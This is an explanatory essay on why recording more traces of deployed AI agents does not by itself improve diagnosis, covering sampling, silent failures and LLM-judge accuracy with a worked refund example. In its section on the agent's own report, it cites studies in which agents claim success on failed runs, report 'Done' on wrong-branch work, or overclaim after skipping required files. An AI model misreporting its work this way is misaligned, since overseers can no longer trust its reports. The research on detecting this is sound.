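# Why recording more traces does not by itself improve the diagnosis of deployed AI systems

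## Traces, evaluations and the argument in outline

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step. The model picks an action, such as looking up an order or editing a file. Other software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model stops. A deployed agent does this for real users or inside a business process, where a mistake wastes somebody's money or time. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, a monitoring vendor's study of data from more than a thousand of its customers, uses "agent" for services with multi-step control flow, tool use or calls to several other services.

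The model is only one part of a deployed AI system. The prompts, tools and control code around it make up the harness, which some papers call a scaffold. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together. The harness also supplies much of the text the model receives. Datadog estimates that 69% of the text its customers send to models consists of system prompts, the standing instructions and tool guidance that developers write. An agent's error can therefore come from the model or from any part of the harness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records and found that many apparent model failures began elsewhere in the system.

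### What a trace records

To find out which part failed, teams record what their agents do. The data a running system emits about itself is called telemetry. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting this data, and its *Observability primer* divides it into logs (timestamped messages), metrics (numbers aggregated over time, such as an error rate) and traces. A trace is the recorded sequence of steps in one run, with their inputs, outputs, timings and statuses. Each step is called a span and carries the identifier of its parent, the larger step it belongs to, so the spans form a tree with the whole run at the root.

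An agent's trace typically records each agent invocation, model call and tool call as a span, as in the system described in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026). Anthropic calls the whole record a transcript, and Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) call it a trajectory in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*. These records get long; *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports tens to a few hundred spans in a typical run, and 64 in a representative run of one agent.

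A much shorter invented case will do for illustration. An online shop has a refund agent that handles 50,000 runs a month. In 4% of them, or 2,000 runs, the agent does the wrong thing. One tenth of those wrong runs, 200 a month or 0.4% of all runs, refund the wrong order. The shop's engineers do not know any of these percentages. They have only the traces, and one of the 200 looks like this:

| Span | Step | Duration | Status | Recorded content |
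|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whole run (parent of spans 2 to 6) | 5.8 s | no error | Customer reports that the kettle that came this week is cracked and wants a refund |
| 2 | Model call | 1.2 s | no error | Decision to look up the customer's orders |
| 3 | Tool call: find orders | 0.3 s | no error | A-118, kettle, $30, ordered 2 March; A-164, kettle, $45, ordered 9 March |
| 4 | Model call | 2.1 s | no error | Decision to refund A-118 |
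| 5 | Tool call: issue refund | 0.6 s | no error | A-118, $30, accepted |
| 6 | Model call | 1.4 s | no error | Reply confirming a $30 refund for the kettle |

The kettle that came this week was A-164. Nothing crashed and the reply was courteous, but the customer is $15 short. This is a silent failure, a run that raises no error and reports success but does not do what was wanted. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which a reimbursement agent files a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and pays for it, while every span in the trace completes successfully.

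### Monitoring and evaluation

Monitoring ordinarily means watching metrics to see whether a service is up and responding. A service can pass that check and still be unreliable. OpenTelemetry's primer gives the example of a shopping site that is up 100% of the time but does not always add black shoes to the cart when a customer chooses them.

Datadog's figures on failed model calls need the same caution. In its customers' traces, 5% of model-call spans recorded an error in February 2026 and 2% in March, and a large part of those errors came from rate limits, the caps that model providers put on request volume. These figures are useful for planning capacity, but they do not measure how often agents get things wrong. Every model call in the kettle run would count as a success. A span's status field has the same limit. According to OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, the default value means that the operation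 finished without an error, and "Ok" means that a developer explicitly marked it as error-free. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) similarly states that "HTTP 200 is not correctness evidence," referring to the web's standard success code.

Evaluation tests whether the result was good by giving a system an input and applying grading logic to its output. The grader can be code, a person or an LLM judge (a language model that grades outputs or traces). Offline evaluation scores the system on a fixed set of test tasks before release, while online evaluation scores it on live traffic. The shop could write an offline task with two kettle orders and a known right answer. Live traffic doesn't come with right answers, and Anthropic lists this lack of ground truth for grading as one drawback of monitoring systems in production.

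Anthropic also separates the transcript from the outcome, meaning the final state of the world outside the agent. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. Tracing provides data for a grader to evaluate, but somebody still has to build the grader, and apparently this often does not happen. Huo and colleagues observe that developers inspect traces while debugging but rarely turn those checks into reusable automated tests.

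### Four tasks inside diagnosis

"Diagnosis" runs together four jobs that need different evidence:

- Detecting a failure means deciding that a run went wrong, which takes some standard of what right would have been.
- Locating its origin means naming the component and the step responsible, and for this an engineer needs the contents of the failed run.
- Finding how common it is means estimating prevalence, the share of all runs in which this sort of failure occurs. That takes a count over many runs, including the good ones.
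- Confirming a fix means comparing the system before and after a change.

A team can do well at one of these and badly at the next. For example, it can detect the kettle failure from a customer's emailed complaint, but the complaint doesn't help the team locate the failure.

Wang, Pei and colleagues ran a small experiment that tests some of these jobs separately. They built 32 tasks in areas such as order processing and incident recovery and ran each three times, for 96 runs. In 72 of the runs they deliberately corrupted one of the agent's decisions. A run passed if the final state was right and the agent had done nothing unsafe on the way. With no intervention, 25% of runs passed. When the agent got a chance to repair its work after a failing final grade, 50% passed. Nearly all of these runs ended in the right state, but the repair could not undo unsafe actions the agent had already taken.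 Adding a detector that watched the run and interrupted it brought the pass rate to 85.4%. A further module that identified the earliest faulty step brought it to 87.5%, a gain of two runs that was not statistically significant.

All four settings used the same monitoring, so the whole rise from 25% to 87.5% came from what the system did with the record. For the same reason, the experiment cannot show how much the recording itself contributed. The faults were also planted and evidently easy to spot, since the detector caught all 72 and raised no false alarms on the 24 clean runs. Faults in live traffic will probably be harder to detect. The experiment also does not test two of the four jobs, estimating prevalence and proving that a lasting change to the agent works, because repairing runs one at a time requires neither.

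### The six premises

The case against relying on more recording has six premises, each about a different place where the work can stall.

1. *Recording grows with traffic but reading does not.* Once the tracing code is in place, every new run produces a trace at almost no human effort, while reading one takes somebody's time. CNCF's *You can't debug what you can't see* (2026), from the foundation that hosts much of the open-source software for running cloud services, describes many agents with hundreds of sessions a day each, too many to review by hand. Software there flags unusual sessions, such as those with loops, high cost or tool errors, and people review the flags. The kettle run would trip none of those three.

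2. *A record shows what happened, not what should have happened.* Span 4 contains the decision to refund A-118. To see that this was a mistake, a reader has to know which kettle came this week, and also what the shop wants its agent to do when a request is ambiguous. Neither is in the trace.

3. *The recorded fields may fit several causes.* Perhaps the order tool is at fault, since it returns order dates where the customer was talking about delivery. Perhaps the system prompt, which this trace leaves out, tells the model to take the oldest matching order. Or the model had every reason to ask the customer and guessed instead. Each explanation fits all six spans, and each calls for a different repair. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 90 studies, conclude that whether a record is sufficient depends on the question and not on the size of the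 trace, and that later analysis cannot faithfully recover what the logging left out.

4. *One record does not show what would have changed the outcome.* Suppose an engineer suspects that the model simply took the first order on the list. Whether it would have chosen correctly from a reversed list is a question about a run that never took place. Wang, Sun and colleagues draw the same line: analysis of recorded runs can pick out plausible sources of a failure, but only changing the suspect and running the agent again tests whether it mattered. Long runs make even the plausible suspects hard to pick, because a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, in an example from Huo and colleagues.

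5. *One run does not show prevalence.* The kettle trace would look exactly the same if such mistakes made up 0.4% of runs, or 10%, or if this were the only one ever. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, observe that practitioners usually inspect a few traces, form a hypothesis and move on, and so miss patterns that appear only across many runs. Their sample finding, from an agent answering expert-level exam questions, is that in 94 of 112 wrong runs that used Python, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. No single trace could yield that figure.

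6. *Noise can hide whether a fix worked.* Agents vary from run to run on identical input. Anthropic works out that an agent with a 75% chance of success per attempt will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, so a clean streak or a broken one means little. The refund agent has the same trouble at scale. With 200 wrong-order refunds expected in a month, chance alone gives the count a standard deviation of about 14, and a drop to 185 after a new prompt might be nothing. That is if somebody counted all of them.

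### A strong and a weak conclusion

More telemetry can still help diagnosis. The premises above do not rule this out, and some of them support it. If the recorded fields fit several causes, a new field may rule some of them out. For example, if span 3 had included delivery dates, the order tool could be ruled out as the cause. And because one run does not show prevalence, an engineer who wants to estimate it needs records of many runs.

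People who build these systems report benefits too. The developers in *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* use traces to work back from a wrong answer to the model call, tool call or choice of agent that caused it. According to the paper, though, too little information passes between agents to follow a request directly from one to the next. Huo and colleagues go further and hold that many agent failures are visible only in the trace. Datadog urges teams to collect comprehensive telemetry. It has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells telemetry products, but the advice may still be sound.

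The weak conclusion is that more volume, meaning more runs recorded in the same way rather than richer records of each run, helps little once something else is the limit. Suppose the shop's engineers read 200 randomly chosen traces a month. They can expect to see about eight wrong runs and, on average, fewer than one wrong-order refund. If traffic and the archive both grow tenfold and the engineers still read 200 traces, they can expect to see the same number of each.

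In this general form, the weak conclusion is close to a truism, since adding more of something that is not the bottleneck will not help much. The more interesting question is whether real teams face some other limit, and which one. The answer may well differ between the four jobs, and it also depends on how the team picks what to read. Manglik and colleagues had experts improve an agent's harness using reports that software had compiled from a whole collection of traces. Scores rose by 30.4 percentage points over the unmodified harness, against 16.2 with reports from the best rival system. That gain came from a better way of reading existing traces, but a bigger archive may be useful to a method that can read everything.

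The factor that limits diagnosis can also change. Suppose the shop writes a search that finds every run in which the customer had two orders for the same product. The results would presumably include many of the 200 wrong-order refunds, and a larger archive would give the engineers more such refunds to compare. Reading time would hold them back much less, but they would then need the delivery date, which no span recorded.

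## How much teams record and how much they read

The first premise is that recording grows with traffic but reading does not. The claim about recording is easy to support. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, a public survey, drew 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. Of the respondents, 89% had some form of observability, which is the ability to see from telemetry what a running system is doing, and 62% had tracing detailed enough to inspect individual steps and tool calls. Fewer ran evaluations, with 52.4% running them offline and 37.3% online. Among respondents with agents already in production, 94% had observability, 71.5% had step-level tracing and 44.8% ran online evaluations. At least 49% of that group, then, could watch their agents but did not score live traffic.

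LangChain sells LangSmith, a product for tracing and evaluating agents, so its survey probably reached people who care more about tracing and evaluation than most developers do. The figures also measure only adoption, so a company with full tracing counts the same whether its engineers read a thousand traces a week or none.

### Who looks at the traces

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how many recorded traces people read, as a share of the total. The evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from vendors. Chase (2026), in *From Traces to Insights*, quotes a practitioner, Dev Shah, on teams that record more than 100,000 traces a day and do "literally nothing" with them. This is an anecdote in a post promoting a LangChain product that summarises traces.

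LangChain's customer story *How Clay uses LangSmith* describes a sales-software company with about 300 million agent runs a month, each of 10 to 30 steps, and 25 to 50 engineers who work with the traces. If all 50 engineers spent a 160-hour month only reading traces, at five minutes each, they would read 96,000, or about one in 3,100. This is a rough upper bound, and the true share must be much lower because the engineers also build agents.

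Clay still gets a lot out of the unread traces. When a customer complains, staff pull up the run and check whether a tool call, the model or the prompt was at fault. The company also compares its recorded usage with its model providers' bills, and the two agree to within about 1%. Both uses depend on a fairly complete archive, even though staff read only a handful of traces for the first and none for the second.

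There is also some evidence that reading grows. According to LangChain's *State of AI 2024 Report* (2024), the number of spans with feedback attached rose 18-fold in a year, in line with overall use of LangSmith. But a growing product gains new customers who bring their own readers, so the figure cannot show whether a single team keeps up when its own traffic rises tenfold. The average trace also grew from 2.8 steps in 2023 to 7.7 in 2024. More recently, Datadog found that the text in a typical model request more than doubled in a year for its median customer and quadrupled for its heaviest users. Some of that text is boilerplate that a reader can skip, but the same number of traces probably now takes longer to read.

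### Checking results without reading traces

Many teams have people check their agents' work. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about agents in production or pilot use. Only 31 of those 86 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. Of those 31, 74% relied on people to verify outputs, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set (a curated collection of tasks with expected outputs) and relied on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a system on live users.

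In production, this human verification often means approving an action before it happens. For instance, one team's agent recommends a fix for a failing service, and an engineer carries it out. Dynatrace, another monitoring vendor, similarly reports that people verify 69% of the decisions its respondents' agents make. This checking can grow with traffic if a business is willing to pay for it, because the agent waits for the person. But the person can judge the proposed action without opening the trace. An employee asked to approve the kettle refund would see a real order, a real customer and a plausible amount.

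Reading logs takes some skill. Wang, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *XAGEN*, interviewed 12 practitioners at one multinational organisation, most of them developers, about debugging multi-agent systems. All 12 described a steep learning curve with the existing tools and logs, and one estimated that installing and learning the tools took a week. Another found errors by checking the terminals of about four servers, and did not know how to do the same for 50 agents. A third added print statements by hand because the logs left out necessary information. This third practitioner needed more recording, so even in this small group, difficulty reading the logs was not the only problem.

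Wang, Koh and colleagues then built a tool that turns the logs into a flowchart, marks suspect steps with an LLM judge and lets users attach comments. Eight participants rated it higher than raw logs plus a commercial dashboard on all four of the study's scales. The study did not measure whether they found errors faster or more accurately, but it does suggest that the effort of reading logs depends partly on how a tool presents them.

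More reading time would not be enough for every team either. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models, and 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One asked colleagues what they would do about a score of 0.5 for groundedness, which measures whether answers are supported by the retrieved documents. The best answer anyone gave was to "monitor for trends." These teams had already looked at their systems' output but did not know what to change.

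### What a reading budget buys

Reading all 50,000 of the refund agent's monthly runs at five minutes a trace would take about 4,170 hours, or 26 people working full time. Five minutes is an assumption, and may be more than a six-span trace needs. Evaluation guidance on hamel.dev suggests spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs, which is about a minute each. The shop would still need five full-time readers at that speed, which is hard to justify for an agent meant to save labour. Readers would need more time per trace if they also had to work out which step went wrong.

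The usual advice is far more modest. hamel.dev's *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025) recommends reviewing at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between, mostly outliers. For the shop, this comes to 0.3% to 0.6% of its runs.

The table shows the results of reading a random sample, assuming the reader recognises every mistake. As before, 4% of runs go wrong in some way and 0.4% refund the wrong order.

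| Traces read | Hours at five minutes each | Expected wrong runs of any kind | Expected wrong-order refunds | Chance of seeing at least one wrong-order refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 4 | 0.4 | 33% |
| 200 | 17 | 8 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 750 | 63 | 30 | 3 | 95% |
| 50,000 | 4,170 | 2,000 | 200 | 100% |

Each trace has a 99.6% chance of not being a wrong-order refund, so the chance that none of 100 traces is one is 0.996 to the power of 100, or about 67%. That leaves a 33% chance of finding at least one.

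The same calculation shows that a sample with no failures proves little. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing none in *n* random traces is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. An engineer who reads 100 random traces without finding a wrong-order refund can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3%. For this shop, a 3% rate would mean 1,500 wrong refunds a month.

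A team can find its common failures by reading a random sample of traces. A sample of 100 has a 98% chance of including at least one of the shop's wrong runs. If an engineer reads 200 and finds eight wrong, the overall failure rate is probably between 2% and 8%, which is precise enough to decide whether the agent needs work. A sample of 200 would work just as well for five million runs, so a team that reads no traces can't blame heavy traffic for not knowing its most common failures.

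The objection is much weaker for rare failures. A team needs about 63 hours of reading to have a 95% chance of finding even one wrong-order refund. Estimating the rate of these refunds to within half its value takes nearly 4,000 traces, which would take two people a month to read. That is probably not worth doing when the harm is $15 a customer, but it would be for an agent that deletes the wrong database in 0.4% of runs.

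### Choosing which traces to read

In a random sample every run has the same chance of selection, so the sample's failure rate is a fair estimate of the overall failure rate. The drawback is that someone reading the sample may mostly see the same execution paths repeated. *Gleaner* (2026) reports that in *Train-Ticket*, a test system for conventional software made of many small services, the most common 24.3% of execution paths account for 82.3% of traces.

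Signal-triggered sampling picks traces that look suspicious, such as those with a bad rating, a long duration or a low score from an LLM judge. It collects examples of a rare failure with little effort, but each signal has limitations. Husain and Shankar (2025) point out in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* that an extreme duration may have nothing to do with quality, that an automated grader favours problems it can already detect, and that user feedback misses whatever users don't report. For example, the kettle customer might not report the missing $15 because they never notice it.

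For the same reason, a triggered sample cannot show how common a failure is. Suppose 300 customers complain in a month, and 60 of the complaints concern wrong-order refunds. The engineers have 60 traces to study and know that at least 60 such failures occurred. But 20% is the share of complaints, not of runs, and the sample does not show how many affected customers did not complain.

Stratified sampling divides the runs into groups and draws a random sample from each. Suppose the shop's search for customers with two orders for the same product returns 1,000 runs, which contain 180 of the 200 wrong-order refunds. The engineers read a random 100 of those runs and a random 100 of the other 49,000. They can expect to find 18 wrong-order refunds in the first sample, compared with fewer than one in a random sample of 200 from all 50,000 runs. Each trace they read represents ten runs in the first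 group or 490 in the second, so they would estimate about 180 wrong-order refunds in the first group and, most likely, none in the second.

This is a valid estimate of prevalence because every run had a known chance of selection. *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (2021) expresses the general problem as a sum over all traces, where each trace counts as 1 if it has the property of interest and 0 otherwise. The estimate can still be very uncertain. By the rule of three, finding no wrong-order refunds in 100 traces from the second group means the rate in that group could still be as high as 3%, which would be almost 1,500 more such refunds. The engineers learned a lot from the search about customers with two similar orders, but nothing about other customers.

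Teams can also use signals to define the groups. Two teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have an LLM judge rate its confidence in each response, then send the low-confidence cases to experts and randomly sample the high-confidence ones. If they keep track of the sampling rates, they can use the same review to find examples of failures and estimate how common failures are. Without the random sample, they would miss the cases where the judge was confident but wrong. Husain and Shankar likewise advise including some random traces in every batch.

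Another way to study a rare failure is to provoke it. When a random sample turns up few problems, Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?*, suggest writing queries to test the prompt's rules. The shop could invent 50 customers with two kettles each. It would soon have plenty of wrong refunds to examine, but it wouldn't know how often real customers have two kettles.

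### Sampling what gets recorded

All of these methods work only if the traces exist. Operators of conventional software often record only a sample of traces because storage is expensive. *Mint* (2024), a study of tracing at the cloud provider Alibaba, found that the services it examined used an average of 7,639 GB a day for traces. The study also measured how often analysts looked up a trace that sampling had discarded.

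Head sampling decides whether to keep a trace at the start of a run, before anyone knows how it will turn out, while tail sampling decides at the end and can keep the unusual ones. Tail sampling would not have kept the kettle trace, which looked ordinary when it finished. *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022) reports that the tracing tool Jaeger uses head sampling by default and keeps 0.1% of requests. At that rate, the refund shop would store 50 traces a month, few enough for one person to read in an afternoon, and would capture a wrong-order refund about once every five months.

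## Deciding that a run has failed

To decide whether the kettle run went wrong, an engineer who opens its trace still needs a standard for what the agent should have done. According to the second premise, the trace does not supply one.

Some failures are clear even with almost no standard for judging the run. A crash leaves an exception in the trace and a timeout leaves a step that ran past its limit, so software can count both. When an agent refuses a request or hands the customer to a person, its last message shows that the task is unfinished. In a silent failure, however, the run raises no error and reports success.

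*Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) measures how often agents fail silently when writing code for mechanical parts such as washers and brackets. A run counted as a silent failure if the code produced a valid solid, the agent declared the part done, and at least one measured property missed the specification. Agents that wrote the code in one go failed silently in 22 of 156 attempts, or 14.1%. With a harness that measured each part and rejected "done" until the agent had seen measurements of its final version, the count fell to 5, or 3.2%. Agents that got the same measurements without that rule failed silently 14 times. On these counts, the measurements account for nearly half of the improvement, although the paper credits the rule.

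### The agent's own report

AppWorld is a benchmark of tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and shopping, with automated tests that check whether each task was done. Using their trace-analysis software at Scale AI, Manglik and colleagues found that the agent had marked 50 of 51 incorrect AppWorld runs complete. In 96% of the failed runs, the agent's verification step checked only whether a call to an app had succeeded, not whether the task was done. The refund agent has the same problem. "Accepted" in span 5 means that the payment system took the instruction, which it would have done for either kettle.

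The figure of 50 in 51 may partly reflect how the agents were built. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, points out that two of the four AppWorld agent designs in the study always write "success" when they finish, even if they failed. Advani therefore kept only the other two designs, which sometimes report failure. Agents with these designs still claimed success in 75.8% of their 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status. In a customer-service benchmark, agents claimed success in a little under half of failed airline and retail runs but in only 3% of failed telecom runs, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That contrast rests on a single telecom domain, so something else about the tasks may explain it.

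Better models do not necessarily give more informative reports. *CURA* (2026), a paper on alarms for computer-using agents, compares two agents on the same 361 tasks. The stronger agent's completion claims were right 80.7% of the time and the weaker agent's 44.9%. But the weaker agent reported failure 142 times and the stronger agent never did, so the stronger agent's reports could not be used to distinguish its successful runs from its failed ones.

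Passing tests can mislead in the same way. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its code and reported "Done", but the branch it pushed to was not the one the requested change was tracking.

Sometimes the trace is enough to expose a false report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents review tasks with a list of required files, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one file entirely unread. Most of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. A record of which files the agent opened is enough to check its report, but only because somebody had already specified which files it had to read.

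### Where a standard can come from

A reference answer is an answer already known to be correct. In *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a question-answering system on 165 benchmark tasks, and the system marked its final answer usable in 98 runs. They compared 30 of those answers with the reference answers, and only 12 were correct. Reference answers suit questions with one right answer, but customers using a deployed system do not supply them.

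A final-state check is code that inspects the state of the world after the run, for example by checking the shop's refund records. Somebody has to write the rule for each kind of task, and a narrow rule rejects good work. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the official rules of several web-agent benchmarks with expert verdicts. Experts agreed with 83.8% of the rules' success verdicts, but only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful passed the rules. For example, a rule that accepts only one product listing fails an agent that finds another valid one.

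Final-state checks also don't assess the steps the agent took. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs a customer-service benchmark had scored as successes. A refund agent that guessed A-164 without asking would pass a final-state check, though the shop might not want it to guess.

Written criteria can cover the agent's conduct as well as the result, if they are clear and complete. Rodrigues and colleagues had an engineer grade 81 parts without seeing the software's verdicts. The engineer and the software disagreed on 14, and 10 of those came from one bracket whose specification could mean a depth of either 40 or 48 mm.

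Missing criteria can be worse than ambiguous ones. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a coffee brand's ordering agent. Its LLM judge scored conversations on intent, brand voice and personalisation, but had no category for the contents of the cart or whether the customer had confirmed the order. In 220 test conversations, the judge's free-text notes described a cart or confirmation problem 114 times, and it scored 113 of these under brand voice. The automatic gate that decided whether a conversation passed did not use the scores, and it passed all 220. The judge's notes already described many of the problems, so a longer record would not have fixed this.

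User complaints cost nothing to collect, but users can't report mistakes they overlook, like the missing $15. They have little reason to check when an agent reports success.

Experts can judge cases that no rule covers, but they overlook things too. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked people to grade runs, then showed them an automated verifier's reasoning and asked again. The graders changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task was done, nearly always from success to failure, after the reasoning revealed something they had missed. Some of the changes may have been deference to the software.

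### Criteria drift

It is hard to settle the criteria before grading starts, though doing so might avoid these problems. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade the output of a model that extracted entities from tweets. They found that people needed criteria in order to grade, but that grading also changed their criteria, which the paper calls criteria drift.

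Some participants added criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two began by rejecting any output with an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of these two also gave a bad grade twice to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because the criteria depend on the outputs people have seen. This was a small study of one task, so it shows that criteria drift happens but not how large it usually is.

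Later work is consistent with this. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) followed a team building an educational chatbot. Experts edited the draft criteria and found disagreements with an LLM judge once they saw its ratings beside the outputs. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) measured drift more directly by asking the same people to rate the same control ideas in two waves. The researchers then subtracted each person's change on those ideas from that person's later ratings of new ideas.

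Code can drift as well, because people revise it. Rodrigues and colleagues tightened their measuring software partway through their study and regraded 519 verdicts. Of these, 18 changed from pass to fail and none changed from fail to pass. Without the revision, they would have missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set.

For the refund shop, drift in the reviewers' criteria can look like a change in the agent. Suppose reviewers in March fail only the runs that refund the wrong order. In April they also start failing runs where the agent guessed correctly between two kettles, because they decide it should have asked. The failure rate rises although the agent hasn't changed. The shop can guard against this by dating its criteria and regrading old traces after each revision. It can also include a few already graded traces in every new batch, which serve the same purpose as the control ideas.

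### Checking an LLM judge against people

Once people have labelled some runs, the shop can test whether an LLM judge reproduces their labels. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of wrong runs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good runs that it passes. (Many papers swap the two because they treat success as the result to detect.) With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the shop's month would look like this:

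| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Good runs | 2,400 | 45,600 | 48,000 |
| All runs | 4,000 | 46,000 | 50,000 |

The judge flags 8% of runs when only 4% are wrong, and 60% of its flags are false. There are 24 good runs for every wrong one, so a 5% error rate on good runs produces more false flags than there are wrong runs. The flags are still useful for finding examples of failures. An engineer who reads 100 flagged traces can expect to find 40 wrong runs, compared with four in a random 100.

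Raw agreement makes a poor summary here. This judge agrees with people on 94.4% of runs, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 96%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge flagged a random 8% of runs, it would agree with people 88.6% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.944 − 0.886) / (1 − 0.886), or about 0.51, compared with zero for the judge that never flags anything.

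Kappa can also be used to check the human annotators. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators label 80 conversations independently. They agreed on 90%, but kappa was only 0.61 because defects were rare. In seven of the eight disagreements, one annotator had caught a defect that the other missed. People should label before they see the judge's verdict, because seeing it pulls their labels towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict.

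### How accurate judges are on agent traces

Lù and colleagues tested 12 LLM judges on 1,302 web-agent runs, and none exceeded 70% precision, meaning that experts disagreed with at least 30% of each judge's success verdicts. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports higher precision for newer text-generating judges, 77% to 89% on 292 runs from the same benchmark, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of 76% to 91% on 931 smartphone runs, depending on the judge. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences.

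Two 2026 studies give more detail about the errors. Rosset and colleagues compared their own system, the Universal Verifier, with two existing judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested a screenshot-reading judge in three environments. The table includes its results for two of them, AndroidWorld and OSWorld.

| Judge | Failed runs accepted as successes | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|
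| WebVoyager (Rosset and colleagues) | 45% | 24% |
| WebJudge (Rosset and colleagues) | 22% | 33% |
| Universal Verifier (Rosset and colleagues) | 1% | 32% |
| Screenshot judge on AndroidWorld (*VeriCUA*) | 15% | 30% |
| Screenshot judge on OSWorld (*VeriCUA*) | 28% | 25% |

The Universal Verifier almost never accepts a failed run, so it suits choosing successful runs as training data. It would be much less useful at the refund shop, where, if its error rates carried over, it would flag about 35% of all runs, and 89% of those flags would be false. The other judges in the table would do about as badly, since they all reject at least 24% of successful runs. Rejecting successful runs matters less on benchmarks, which contain many failures, than at a shop where 96% of runs are good. The invented judge is optimistic by comparison, since it rejects only 5% of good runs.

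The error rates may not carry over, since refund runs are short and websites are messy. Judges can also do very well when given precise criteria. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge with a checklist agreed with human annotators on 97% of 100 smartphone runs (kappa 0.94). Access to the environment helps too. The main system in *VeriCUA*, which inspects the app's state as well as the screenshots, accepted only 7.7% of failed AndroidWorld runs, though it left 18% of runs undecided.

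Giving the judge more text to read may help much less. Advani tested how well five judge models could tell false claims of success from true ones, measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen false claim gets a more suspicious score than a true one. Guessing scores 0.5. No judge exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification, because confident closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83, but it had to learn from runs whose outcomes were known, and its score fell to about 0.69 when it was moved between airline and retail tasks. The judge models are old, and newer ones may do better.

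### Correcting the failure rate

An inaccurate judge can still give a good estimate of how many runs fail, if the shop knows its error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The flags come from two groups, the wrong runs that the judge catches and the good runs that it flags by mistake:

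observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the shop this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, which recovers the true 4%. The correction does not show which of the 4,000 flags are false.

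The formula fails when sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then flags good and wrong runs at the same rate and the denominator is zero. Close to that point, small errors in the inputs produce large errors in the estimate. The result is also negative whenever the observed rate is below 1 − specificity. Three of four corrected rates in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* were negative, and the specificity used there was estimated from three labels. If the judge flags nothing, no correction can recover the failures it missed. In one batch of 100 conversations, Zhang and colleagues' gate reported no failures, while human review confirmed 23 defects.

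When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the judge's specificity. If the judge flagged 8% of runs and the shop believed the judge's specificity was 92% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be zero. If the shop measures the judge's error rates by labelling 250 random traces, of which 240 are good and 10 wrong, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula. Counting the wrong runs among the same 250 traces gives a standard error of 1.2 points, so the shop would get a better estimate without the judge. Almost all the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes from the 250 human labels, so running the judge on ten times as many traces would barely reduce it.

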